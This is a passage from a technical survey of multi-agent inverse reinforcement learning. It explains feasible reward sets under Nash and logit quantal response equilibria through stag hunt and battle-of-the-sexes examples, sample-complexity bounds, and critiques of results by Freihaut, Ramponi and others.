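
The correlated equilibrium methods relied on a true assumption, but the linear programme still did worse than the noisy-response method on the traffic data. The fitting method therefore mattered as well as the solution concept. The noisy-response method was less stable in the game of chicken, where its error was 0.433 after 1,000 observations.

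In a third test, a signal privately told each simulated driver whether to go or wait, and the drivers obeyed. From 500 observations, the maximum-likelihood method predicted 86.4% of decisions correctly and the linear programme 41.8%. In the final test, the drivers had no signal and acted independently, with no guarantee of any equilibrium. The noisy-response method predicted 72.6% of decisions correctly whether the noise level was fixed in advance or estimated for each driver, though the estimated levels matched the frequencies of joint actions better. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues report that the correlated equilibrium methods no longer fitted well but give no accuracy for them, so the size of the noisy-response method's advantage is unknown.

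## The full set of rewards that explains an observed Nash equilibrium

Most of the methods described so far return a single reward, chosen largely by a rule that the researcher supplies, such as a prior or a preference for high entropy. The alternative is to describe every reward that fits the behaviour and postpone the choice. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) began this line of work for a single agent in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. They studied the whole set of such rewards, called the feasible reward set, to learn how errors in the data lead to errors in the reward. Studying any one method would have mixed those errors with the effects of its selection rule.

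### The single-agent formula

A reward is feasible for one agent when the observed policy is optimal under it. Every action that the agent takes in a state must then be worth exactly as much as the state itself, and every action it never takes must be worth the same or less. Let $\zeta(s,a)\ge 0$ be the shortfall of an action that the agent never takes. The action value is $V(s)$ for the actions it takes and $V(s)-\zeta(s,a)$ for the others. Since the action value is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, rearranging gives

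$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(a\mid s)=0\}.$$

Any function $V$ and any non-negative $\zeta$ produce a feasible reward, and every feasible reward has this form. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping with potential $-V$, and they depend on the environment but not on what the agent did. The policy determines only which actions may have a shortfall. It doesn't determine the size of the shortfalls, because observing an agent take the best action doesn't reveal how much worse the alternatives were.

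The unknown shortfalls matter when someone wants to reuse the reward in another environment. Two feasible rewards that agree on the best action in the old environment may disagree in a new one, where that action leads to different states. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that every reward feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one. They consider some such assumption unavoidable when the observer has seen the agent in only one environment.

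The formula carries over to a team that shares one reward and acts optimally as a unit. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the action with the joint action and changes nothing else. If the two hunters were such a team and always hunted stag together, an observer could conclude that no other pair of choices has a higher reward. An observer learns less from agents who each pursue their own reward, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only the gains that one agent could make by changing its own behavior alone.

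### The formula for a pure equilibrium

The definition of the feasible reward set that Freihaut and Ramponi give for Markov games covers mixed equilibria as well as pure ones, but their explicit formula is for pure equilibria, in which each agent takes one particular action in each state. Let $\mathbf a^*(s)$ be the observed joint action. The rewards of agent $i$ that satisfy the definition are those of the form

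$$R_i(s,\mathbf a)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,V_i(s')-\zeta_i(s,\mathbf a),$$

where $V_i$ is any function of the state and $\zeta_i$ depends on who departs from the observed play:

- If nobody does, $\zeta_i(s,\mathbf a)=0$.
- If only agent $i$ does, $\zeta_i(s,\mathbf a)\ge 0$, since a deviation that agent $i$ could make alone must not pay.
- If any other agent does, $\zeta_i(s,\mathbf a)$ can be any number, positive or negative.

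The function $V_i$ gives the value of each state to agent $i$ in equilibrium. The formula subtracts the discounted value of the next state because an action that leads to better states needs less immediate reward to reach the same value.

The last case differs from the printed formula, which sets $\zeta_i$ to zero whenever another agent departs from the observed play. In the stag hunt, the printed formula would require a hunter's reward to be 4 whenever the partner hunts hare. The true rewards are 0 and 2, so it would exclude the game that produced the behaviour. The formula above follows Freihaut and Ramponi's own definition, which does not constrain these rewards. The stag hunt example in their appendix does not constrain them either.

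Suppose both hunters in the stag hunt are observed hunting stag. There is no next state, so $V_i=4$. Hunting hare while the partner hunts stag has a shortfall of 1. When the partner hunts hare, the free terms are 4 for stag and 2 for hare. The observer does not know these values, only that the shortfall is not negative.

### One, two or three equilibria of the stag hunt

A hunter's choices depend only on $x$, the gain from hunting stag rather than hare when the other hunts stag, and $y$, the same gain when the other hunts hare. Each hunter's feasible set is therefore a region of the $(x, y)$ plane. Observing the pair play more than one equilibrium shrinks this region.

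| Equilibria observed | Feasible region | Hunters who remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | $x\ge 0$, $y$ free (a half-plane) | Those who want to match the partner, and those who prefer stag whatever the partner does |
| Both hunt stag, and both hunt hare | $x\ge 0$, $y\le 0$ (a quadrant) | Those who want to match, however sure of the partner they need to be |
| These two and the mixed equilibrium | $y=-2x$, $x\ge 0$ (a ray) | Those who want to match and need the partner to hunt stag with probability above 2/3 |

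An observer who knows only that the rewards lie in the half-plane cannot tell whether the game is a stag hunt. Knowing that they lie in the quadrant settles this, up to indifference on its edges, but not how likely the partner must be to hunt the stag for a hunter to join in. A hunter with $x=10$ and $y=-1$ would hunt the stag with a partner who does so one time in ten, while a hunter with $x=1$ and $y=-10$ would need a partner who does so more than ten times in eleven. The mixed equilibrium fixes the ratio of $x$ to $y$ through the equation $2x+y=0$ found earlier.

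Only the scale is unknown on the ray. A hunter with $x=1$ and $y=-2$ has the same best responses to every partner as one with $x=10$ and $y=-20$. The ray ends at $x=y=0$, where the hunter is indifferent to every outcome. Observing any number of equilibria cannot rule out this point, because an indifferent hunter is in equilibrium whatever it does.

### Feasible rewards with bad equilibria

When a single agent has a reward with strictly positive shortfalls, the observed policy is the only optimal one, so planning with that reward in the same environment returns it. Rewards with zero shortfalls, such as constant ones, make other policies optimal too, but all optimal policies for a given reward have the same value. In a game, even a feasible reward with strictly positive shortfalls can have several equilibria with different values, and agents trained on it may settle on one that the demonstrators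 never played and that is bad under the true rewards.

Freihaut and Ramponi make this precise in Proposition 3.4 for a perfectly observed equilibrium in a known environment. They show that a reward from the feasible set can have an equilibrium whose Nash gap in the true game is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are at most of this order, so the gap can be about as large as any gap in the game.

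The construction uses two agents who each choose $a_1$ or $a_2$ in a starting state. Their joint choice leads to one of three states, where they stay forever. The true game is a battle of the sexes, where two people want to do the same thing but disagree about which, though Freihaut and Ramponi's figure labels it a stag hunt. The table lists the rewards for the joint choice, with agent 1's first, and the reward each agent receives at every later step.

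| Joint choice | True rewards | True reward per later step | Recovered rewards | Recovered reward per later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1,a_1$ | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| $a_1,a_2$ | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| $a_2,a_1$ | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| $a_2,a_2$ | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

The observer sees both agents choose $a_1$, which is an equilibrium under both the true and the recovered rewards. Suppose instead that agent 1 chooses $a_1$ and agent 2 chooses $a_2$, with $\gamma=0.9$, so that a reward of 1 at every later step is worth 9. Under the recovered rewards, agent 1 gets $-1+9=8$ and would get $-11$ by switching, while agent 2 gets 11 either way. Neither gains by switching, so this mismatch is an equilibrium of the recovered game. In the true game, the same choices give both agents nothing, now or later, and either could get 11 by switching. The opposite mismatch is also an equilibrium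 of the recovered game, and its true Nash gap is 12, the highest value any agent can reach in the true game. Both agents choosing $a_2$ is an equilibrium of the true game but not of the recovered one.

Agents trained on the recovered rewards might reach any of the three pure equilibria. If each is equally likely, the expected gap is at least $2/(3(1-\gamma))$, or 6.7 at $\gamma=0.9$. The exact expected gap in this example is 7.7.

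As printed, the proposition covers any algorithm that returns a feasible, non-constant reward. This is stronger than the proof supports, because the proof shows only that one bad feasible reward exists, and an algorithm need not choose it. Suppose an algorithm gives each agent a reward of 1 for taking its observed action and 0 for anything else. This reward is feasible and not constant, and the observed policy is its only equilibrium, so agents trained on it reproduce the observed play and the gap is zero. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest looking for algorithms that make the observed equilibrium the only one. However, this reward only restates the policy, so it is no more useful in a new environment than copying the behaviour.

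The example also relies on ties. Agent 2 is indifferent between $a_1$ and $a_2$ when agent 1 chooses $a_1$, which corresponds to $x=0$ in the stag hunt. If each agent strictly preferred the observed action when the other agent chose it too, neither mismatch could be an equilibrium. With three actions each, no tie is needed. Observing both agents choose $a_1$ does not constrain the rewards when one chooses $a_2$ and the other $a_3$, so a recovered reward can make that pair a strict equilibrium even if it is poor in the true game.

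Freihaut and Ramponi also ran the example numerically. They computed an equilibrium of the starting state and used an inverse method to pick a reward under which it remained an equilibrium. Then they listed the equilibria of the recovered game, drew one at random and measured its Nash gap in the original game. Over 10,000 repetitions, the recovered games had equilibria that the original lacked, and agents could exploit them under the true rewards. The averages depend on how the inverse method picks its reward, which the paper does not specify, so the experiment shows that the failure happens but is a poor guide to how often it would happen with a particular method.

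Freihaut and Ramponi's other experiment gave better results for rewards learned from a single equilibrium. Two agents walked to their goals on a grid of nine squares. The observer drew a random reward and looked for a feasible one near it that favoured the observed actions by a wide margin. They then changed the grid to test whether the learned reward still worked. When some upward moves began to fail half the time, copying the experts' behaviour still worked reasonably well. When an obstacle appeared in the middle, an agent that copied the old path never reached its goal, which gave the largest possible Nash gap. The learned reward did better than copying in the changed grids, especially with more samples, but in the original grid copying did better at first. They chose the environment for its simplicity, and a rule that prefers wide margins avoids the ties on which the constructed example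 depends.

### Requiring every equilibrium to survive

Freihaut and Ramponi propose a stricter definition, under which a reward is feasible only if every Nash equilibrium of the true game is also an equilibrium under that reward. (They print a strict inequality, but no reward could satisfy it because each policy ties with itself, so they evidently mean the weak one.) The new feasible set is the intersection of the feasible sets for the individual equilibria. In the stag hunt it is the ray $y=-2x$. In the constructed example it excludes the recovered reward, because the equilibrium on $a_2$ is not an equilibrium under that reward.

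Few observers could use this definition, because it requires knowing every Nash equilibrium of the game. Observers see only the equilibrium the agents have settled on, and calculating the others would require the true rewards, which the observer is trying to find. Even with the rewards, computing a single Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is intractable in general.

The definition also does not help when a game has only one equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so an observer who has seen every equilibrium has learned only that $y\le 0$. The stag hunt rewards $x=1$ and $y=-2$ satisfy this condition. They preserve the mutual defection equilibrium but add mutual cooperation as a new one, which the definition allows even though a player in the true game could gain 2 by defecting from mutual cooperation.

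Intersecting feasible sets works better when the records come from different situations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh et al., 2026) uses this approach for a single-agent task with several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a declared bound on how far its behaviour falls short of optimal, which adds a linear constraint on the reward. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends a share $\alpha$ of its discounted time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and its declared bound is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of pairs already visited. Constant rewards satisfy every such constraint, much as the indifferent hunter is consistent with every equilibrium. In games, the natural counterpart of a new demonstrator is a new opponent or environment,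 which a later section discusses.

### Estimating the set from limited data

So far the observer has known the joint policy and the transition probabilities exactly. With only estimates of both, the observer obtains an estimated feasible set, whose distance from the true one is usually measured by the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. It has to cover both directions because an estimate that contained every conceivable reward would include all the feasible ones, but also many that are far from any feasible reward.

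For a single agent, Metelli and colleagues show that each truly feasible reward $R$ has a match $\hat R$ in the estimated set with

$$|R-\hat R|\;\le\;\zeta\;\mathbf 1\{\text{the agent never takes } a \text{ but the estimate has it taking } a\}\;+\;\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big|.$$

To remove the policy error, the observer only needs to know one action that the agent takes in each state. To match each estimated reward to a true one, which is the other direction, the observer needs to know every action that the agent takes in each state. The team assumes that the agent always takes the same action in a given state, which makes the two requirements the same.

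Freihaut and Ramponi measure the distance between the true and estimated sets of feasible rewards by comparing the equilibria the rewards produce. For every truly feasible reward, the estimated set must contain one whose equilibria have a Nash gap of at most $\varepsilon$ under the true reward, and the same must hold with the two sets swapped. This is consistent with the bad equilibria of the previous example, because the criterion guarantees that the estimated set contains a good substitute for the true reward but does not identify which reward it is.

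Their algorithm assumes a simulator that the observer can query for any state and joint action. It draws the same number of samples for each combination until the estimated error is small enough. The number of samples is at most of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\prod_{i}|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A_i|$ the number of agent $i$'s actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. State values can be as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so an error in the transition probabilities leads to a reward error of that size times $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ samples per combination. The reward error then accumulates over the future, which contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Setting the product equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ squares everything, hence the fourth power. (The correction to their explicit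 formula does no harm here, because an estimated reward can copy the free terms of the true one.)

The number of samples needed is large mainly because it grows with the product of the agents' action counts. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions to sample in each state, and ten such agents have 9,765,625. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that learning an equilibrium from known rewards can also require exponentially many samples in the number of agents. Learning the policies takes few samples because the equilibrium is assumed to be pure, so the observer has to see each agent act only once in each state.

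### Exact and approximate play in one-shot games

When agents randomise, the hard part is estimating their policies. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies this difficulty in a setting without transitions. Two players with $n$ actions each repeat a one-shot game with unknown payoffs between $-1$ and $1$. They draw their actions independently from a fixed Nash equilibrium, and the observer sees only the actions. The goal is to estimate the set of feasible payoffs to within $\varepsilon$ in Hausdorff distance, with error probability at most $\delta$.

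Without further assumptions, no finite number of observations is enough. Suppose a hunter's partner always goes for the stag. (Barbara and colleagues state the example in terms of losses, but the logic is the same.) If the hunter also always hunts stag, every $x\ge 0$ is feasible. If the hunter hunts hare once in a million rounds, equilibrium requires indifference, so $x=0$. Payoffs of 1 for stag and $-1$ for hare are feasible for the first hunter, but the nearest feasible payoffs for the second are 0 and 0, a distance of 1 away. Yet the two hunters' records will probably be identical for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Seeing the second hunter choose hare at least once with 95% probability takes about 3 million rounds, and it would take longer if the hunter chose hare even less often.

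The trouble arises because exact equilibrium requires every action a player ever takes, however rarely, to be equally good (an equation), while an action the player never takes only has to be no better (an inequality). The pure-equilibrium assumption of the previous subsection avoids this problem because it rules out rare second actions in advance.

Barbara and colleagues first restore learnability by assuming that each player plays each action either never or with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The observer records how often each action is played and returns all payoffs for which these frequencies are an equilibrium, a set described by linear inequalities. Once the observer has correctly identified which actions the players use, every payoff in the estimated set has a match in the true set, and vice versa, whose entries differ by at most four times the total error in the *other* player's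 frequencies. In the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, the partner chooses stag with probability $2/3$, which gives $y=-2x$. An estimate of $0.70$ would give $y=-2.33x$, and $0.60$ would give $y=-1.5x$. This slope does not depend on how precisely the observer knows the hunter's own frequencies.

Their other way out is to assume only that the players are close to equilibrium, so that neither can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. The feasible set then consists of all payoffs under which the observed play is an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium. For the hunter who always hunts stag with a stag-hunting partner, this means $x\ge-\alpha$. For one who hunts hare with probability $p$, it means

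$$-\frac{\alpha}{1-p}\;\le\;x\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{p}.$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and $p=0.05$, the upper limit is 4, which has no effect because payoffs between $-1$ and $1$ differ by at most 2. The two hunters' lower limits are $-0.2$ and $-0.21$, so their feasible sets are now almost identical and confusing the hunters does little damage.

| Players' behaviour | Observations needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors |
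|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | No finite number is always enough |
| Exact equilibrium, each action used has probability at least $p_{\min}$ | $\dfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log(1/(1-p_{\min}))}+\dfrac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$ |
| $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium, small $\varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}$ |

Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can achieve better rates on the hardest games. In the second row, the term with $p_{\min}$ comes from having to find out which actions the players use at all, and the other term comes from estimating how often they use them. The rate for approximate play holds when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than roughly $1/\sqrt n$. For larger $\varepsilon$, their upper bound has an additional term that their lower bound does not match. All the rates also hold for zero-sum games, which need a separate proof because one payoff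 matrix has to satisfy both players' conditions.

The factor $1/\alpha$ comes from actions that a player takes with probability $p$ close to $\alpha/2$. At exactly $p=\alpha/2$, the upper limit on $x$ is 2, which excludes nothing, but if $p$ is higher by a factor of $1+3\varepsilon$, the limit falls to $2/(1+3\varepsilon)$ and excludes some payoffs. To tell these cases apart, the observer must estimate $p$ to within a relative error of a few multiples of $\varepsilon$. Because the action is rare, this takes about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ observations.

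Barbara and colleagues improve on the $1/\alpha^2$ that a straightforward analysis would have given by using the equilibrium condition. A player who loses at most $\alpha$ on average can take actions that lose the maximum of 2 at most a fraction $\alpha/2$ of the time. The damaging errors therefore involve only events with a small total probability, whose counts vary little.

A large $\alpha$ makes the set easier to estimate but also makes it larger. With $\alpha=0.1$, an observer who sees both hunters always hunting stag cannot rule out that a hunter would slightly prefer to hunt hare while the partner hunts stag. The tolerance should therefore reflect how close to equilibrium the players are. If they play an exact equilibrium but the observer has no lower bound on the probabilities of their rare actions, estimating the set for a small positive $\alpha$ is still safe, because that set always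 contains the true payoffs.

These results assume that the players' strategies never change, which excludes players still learning the game. They also apply only to single-round games, while Freihaut and Ramponi's bound for Nash experts allows many states but requires a pure equilibrium.

### Choosing from the set

Someone who needs one reward must still choose it from the set, and in single-agent problems the choice matters even when the set is accurate. Metelli and colleagues compared four selection rules on 200 randomly generated decision problems. Three used a definite criterion, such as the widest margin or maximum entropy, and the fourth picked a feasible reward at random. The random rule improved with more data because the set shrank, but its error was harder to bring close to zero than that of the other rules. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli,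 2025) shows that the best choice depends on what the reward is for and may lie outside the feasible set.

Barbara and colleagues similarly distinguish between analysing a game and training new agents to play it. In auctions, pricing and security, an analyst can use the entire set to find which payoffs are compatible with the players' behaviour, and can narrow it later with further knowledge, for example that the game is symmetric. Training new agents on one member of the set is riskier, for the reasons Freihaut and Ramponi give, unless something guarantees a unique equilibrium.

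Computation also limits the approach. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) report in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no existing algorithm for estimating a single agent's feasible set scales to problems with many states. Applied work on recorded behaviour mostly estimates one representative reward instead of the full set. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, consider only rewards that depend on the state in which the agents arrive, and look for a representative one for each agent.

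## How noisy best responses narrow the set of rewards

When agents play a pure Nash equilibrium, the observer cannot tell how large the shortfall $\zeta_i$ of an unused action is. An agent in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) sometimes takes inferior actions, and takes them less often the larger their shortfalls are. Freihaut and Ramponi use the frequency of these actions to measure their shortfalls, which turns the Nash inequalities into equations.

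### From frequencies to rewards

In a QRE, agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\bar Q_i(s,a_i)/\lambda)$, where $\bar Q_i$ is the action value averaged over the other agents' play. Taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-V_i(s),\qquad V_i(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a_i'}\exp\!\big(\bar Q_i(s,a_i')/\lambda\big).$$

The term $V_i(s)$ comes from the denominator of the choice rule. It equals the value of the state to the agent, including the bonus for randomness that goes with noisy choice in a Markov game. The averaged action value is the averaged immediate reward $\bar R_i$ plus the discounted value of the next state under the averaged transitions $\bar P_i$. Substituting this and rearranging gives Freihaut and Ramponi's central equation:

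$$\bar R_i(s,a_i)=\lambda\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V_i(s').$$

The left side is the reward for an action, averaged over the other agents' actions. The first term on the right is zero for an action the agent always takes and becomes more negative the rarer the action is. It is $-0.69\lambda$ for an action taken half the time and $-6.9\lambda$ for one taken once in a thousand times. The two terms in $V_i$ are potential shaping terms, as in the single-agent formula, and the observer does not know them.

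The quantity $-\lambda\log\pi_i$ now replaces the unknown shortfall, and the observer can calculate it from the record if $\lambda$ is known. When $\lambda$ is very small, an action with shortfall $\zeta$ has a probability of roughly $e^{-\zeta/\lambda}$. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the action soon becomes too rare to observe, and its shortfall is unknown again.

The equation constrains only averages. For two agents with actions $a$ and $b$, Freihaut and Ramponi's Lemma 3.6 solves it for a single reward of the first agent:

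$$R_1(s,a,b)=\frac{1}{\pi_2(b\mid s)}\Big(\lambda\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+V_1(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_1(s'\mid s,a)V_1(s')-\sum_{b'\ne b}\pi_2(b'\mid s)\,R_1(s,a,b')\Big).$$

The observer can choose any function $V_1$ and any rewards against all of the partner's actions except $b$. The formula then gives the reward against $b$ that brings the average to the required level. It divides by $\pi_2(b\mid s)$ because the less often the partner plays $b$, the more the reward against $b$ must change to shift the average by a given amount.

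Every feasible reward has this form, since the derivation above applies to any QRE. The converse takes one more step. Suppose that a reward satisfies the averaged equation for some function $V_1$, and let $V^{\pi}$ be the value, bonus included, that agent 1 gets from its observed policy. Inserting the reward into the recursion for $V^{\pi}$ cancels the logarithms and leaves

$$V^{\pi}(s)-V_1(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^{\pi}(s')-V_1(s')\mid s\big].$$

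The largest absolute difference between the two functions is then at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it must be zero. The chosen $V_1$ is therefore the agent's true value function under this reward, and the choice rule returns exactly the observed policy.

With $N$ states, $M$ actions for the agent and $K$ for its partner, the agent has $NMK$ unknown rewards. There are $NM$ equations, but they contain the $N$ unknown values $V_i(s)$, so they impose only $N(M-1)$ constraints on the rewards. This leaves $N+NM(K-1)$ degrees of freedom. With ten states and five actions each, there are 40 constraints on 250 rewards, which leaves 210 degrees of freedom. For a single agent, $K=1$ and only the $N$ values of the potential remain free, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found. Each additional partner action adds $NM$ unknowns and no constraints.

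### One line through the stag hunt

At $\lambda=0.25$, one QRE of the stag hunt has each hunter choosing stag with probability 0.976. The log-odds of stag over hare are $\log(0.976/0.024)=3.71$, and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives an average gain of 0.929 from hunting stag. Averaging the two gains over the partner's choices gives

$$0.976\,x+0.024\,y=0.929.$$

The true gains $x=1$ and $y=-2$ lie on this line. So do $x=0.95$ and $y=0$, which describe a hunter for whom chasing a stag alone is no worse than catching a hare. The second pair lacks the risk that makes the game a stag hunt, but even a perfect record of this equilibrium is not enough to tell the two pairs apart.

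The line is still much narrower than the half-plane $x\ge0$, which was all the observer could infer from two hunters who always hunt stag. If the observer also knows that every reward lies between 0 and 4, then $y$ lies between $-4$ and 4, and $x$ must lie between 0.85 and 1.05. The record thus nearly determines $x$, the gain that the hunters face in 98% of rounds, but gives almost no information about $y$.

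The gain that the record determines depends on the equilibrium. The table lists the three equilibria at $\lambda=0.25$ and the only one at $\lambda=1$. For each equilibrium, it also gives a false pair of gains that fits the record as well as the true pair.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of stag | Equation | A false pair that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.976 | $0.976x+0.024y=0.929$ | $x=0.95,\ y=0$: no risk in hunting stag |
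| 0.25 | 0.765 | $0.765x+0.235y=0.295$ | $x=-0.5,\ y=2.88$: a game of chicken |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | $y\approx-2$ | $x=-1,\ y=-2$: hare is always better |
| 1 | 0.196 | $0.196x+0.804y=-1.412$ | $x=-1,\ y=-1.51$: hare is always better |

A single QRE is therefore not enough to identify what kind of game the hunters are in, just as a single Nash equilibrium was not. All four lines pass through the true point, so two of them would determine both gains. A later section covers such data, which come from several opponents or environments.

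The number on the right-hand side of each equation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the observer knows $\lambda$. Otherwise, the 0.929 in the first row could be any positive number, and the line widens into a half-plane again. (The next section discusses how to estimate $\lambda$.) The second is the logit formula, which follows if each action's value carries an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a QRE with a less specific error distribution can fit any behaviour in any single-round game, even under strong restrictions on the errors. So without an assumption like the logit form, any rewards are compatible with any record.

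The logit formula can fail when mistakes have a different cause. Suppose a hunter prefers stag but absent-mindedly goes after a hare in 2.4% of rounds, however much is at stake. The record would be the same whether $x$ were 1 or 100, and the formula would return about 1 in both cases. If the observer assumes only that agents choose better actions more often than worse ones, they can conclude that hunting stag is better on average, $0.976x+0.024y>0$, but nothing more.

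### Whether the equilibrium is unique

Freihaut and Ramponi's second reason for using the QRE is that they treat it as unique. Entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to each agent's reward, makes the softmax choice exactly optimal, so the equilibria of the modified game are the QREs of the original. They cite Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), whose work concerns competitive games, for the claim that only one equilibrium remains.

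The stag hunt is not a competitive game, and there the claim holds at $\lambda=1$ but fails at $\lambda=0.25$. The QRE is unique when $\lambda$ is above about 0.32. As $\lambda$ falls to that value, two more equilibria appear together at a probability of about 0.88, and below it there are always three.

Zero-sum games behave as Freihaut and Ramponi describe. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, write the regularised game with payoff matrix $U$ as

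$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\;\mu^{\top}U\nu+\lambda H(\mu)-\lambda H(\nu),$$

where $H$ is entropy. They use this form to show that a solution exists, and uniqueness follows in a few lines. If there were two equilibria, $(\mu,\nu)$ and $(\mu',\nu')$, then $(\mu',\nu)$ would also be one, because players can mix and match equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game. Both $\mu$ and $\mu'$ would then maximise the objective against $\nu$. But the entropy term makes the objective strictly concave in $\mu$, so it has only one maximum, and the two policies must be equal. The same argument applies to $\nu$.

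In a zero-sum game with two actions per player, if player 1 becomes more likely to choose its first action as player 2 does, then player 2 must become less likely to choose its first action as player 1 does. One response curve rises and the other falls, so they cross once. In the stag hunt, both curves rise, so they can cross three times.

A unique Nash equilibrium does not guarantee a unique QRE either. Harris, McCallum and Harre (2023), in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, found games with one Nash equilibrium and several logit equilibria, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose both players get 1 for mutual cooperation and 0.1 for mutual defection, and when only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating then lowers a player's payoff by 10 if the other cooperates but only by 0.1 if the other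 defects. At $\lambda=0.5$, both players cooperate about 10% of the time in one equilibrium. In two others, one player cooperates 45% of the time and the other almost never does. The first player loses little by cooperating because the other almost always defects, and the second gains a lot by defecting because the first often cooperates.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proved that a QRE always exists. Their uniqueness result is only about the limit as the noise goes to zero, where the logit form picks out one Nash equilibrium in almost all games. The path to that equilibrium starts at a very high temperature, where every agent acts almost at random, and follows the QRE continuously as $\lambda$ falls. In the stag hunt, the probability of hunting stag along this path starts at one half, passes through 0.196 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.0003 at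 $\lambda=0.25$, and ends with both hunters hunting hare. The equilibrium at 0.976 is not on the path, but it is still a QRE, and real hunters could be playing it.

Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, studied large populations whose members keep adjusting to one another through the logit rule. With enough noise, the population converges to a single logit equilibrium from any starting point. With sufficiently little noise, every strict Nash equilibrium, in which any agent would lose by switching, is stable. The stag hunt has two strict Nash equilibria. At $\lambda=0.25$, two hunters who start with the same probability and repeatedly respond to each other end up at 0.976 if they start above 0.765, and at 0.0003 if they start below it.

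The existence of several QREs does not affect the equations for the rewards, which hold at whichever QRE the agents play. It matters when someone uses a recovered reward to predict behaviour or train new agents. Even with the true rewards and the true $\lambda$, new agents might settle on hunting hares when the demonstrators hunted stags, earning about 2 per round instead of 3.9. Freihaut and Ramponi's accuracy criterion for regularised games does not count this loss, because it measures only what one agent could gain by deviating alone, and that gain is zero at any QRE once the bonus for randomness is included.

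### Do recovered games keep their equilibria?

Freihaut and Ramponi repeated their battle of the sexes experiment using a QRE instead of a Nash equilibrium as the observation. To find the QRE, they let each player respond to the other's current policy until neither policy changed. The rest of the procedure was the same.

With QRE observations, the recovered games had no new pure equilibria, and the recovered rewards correlated much more strongly with the true ones, both in value and in rank order. Freihaut and Ramponi's explanation is that an agent in a QRE takes every action with positive probability, so the observations contain evidence about all of them.

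However, the equations alone do not rule out new equilibria in this game. For agent 1, the gain from choosing $a_1$ over $a_2$ is 3 if the other agent chooses $a_1$ and $-2$ if it chooses $a_2$. For agent 2, the gains are 2 and $-3$. At $\lambda=2$ the QRE is unique, with agent 1 choosing $a_1$ 54% of the time and agent 2 choosing it 46% of the time. These probabilities fit the true gains, but they also fit gains of $-2$ and 2.29 for agent 1 and $-2$ and 1.67 for agent 2. With those gains, each agent does better by choosing the opposite of the other's action, so the two pure equilibria are the mismatched action pairs, which give zero reward in the true game. Neither of the original pure equilibria is an equilibrium under the alternative gains.

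The good result in the experiment must therefore come partly from the rule that chose the rewards, or from the temperature. Freihaut and Ramponi report neither the rule nor the temperature. At $\lambda=1$ this game has three QREs. In the one where the agents choose $a_1$ with probabilities 0.88 and 0.80, any reward that fits the record without very large payoffs preserves the equilibrium in which both choose $a_1$ and adds no mismatch. So the experiment supports the claim that an observer usually learns more from noisy experts than from a pure Nash equilibrium, but it does not show that one QRE is enough to recover the game.

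### How many observations the equations need

Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the amount of data needed when the observer must estimate both the policies and the transitions. They assume the same kind of simulator as for pure Nash experts, and that each agent takes every action in every state with probability at least $\Delta_{\min}$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most of order

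$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\,|A_1|\,|A_2|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4}.$$

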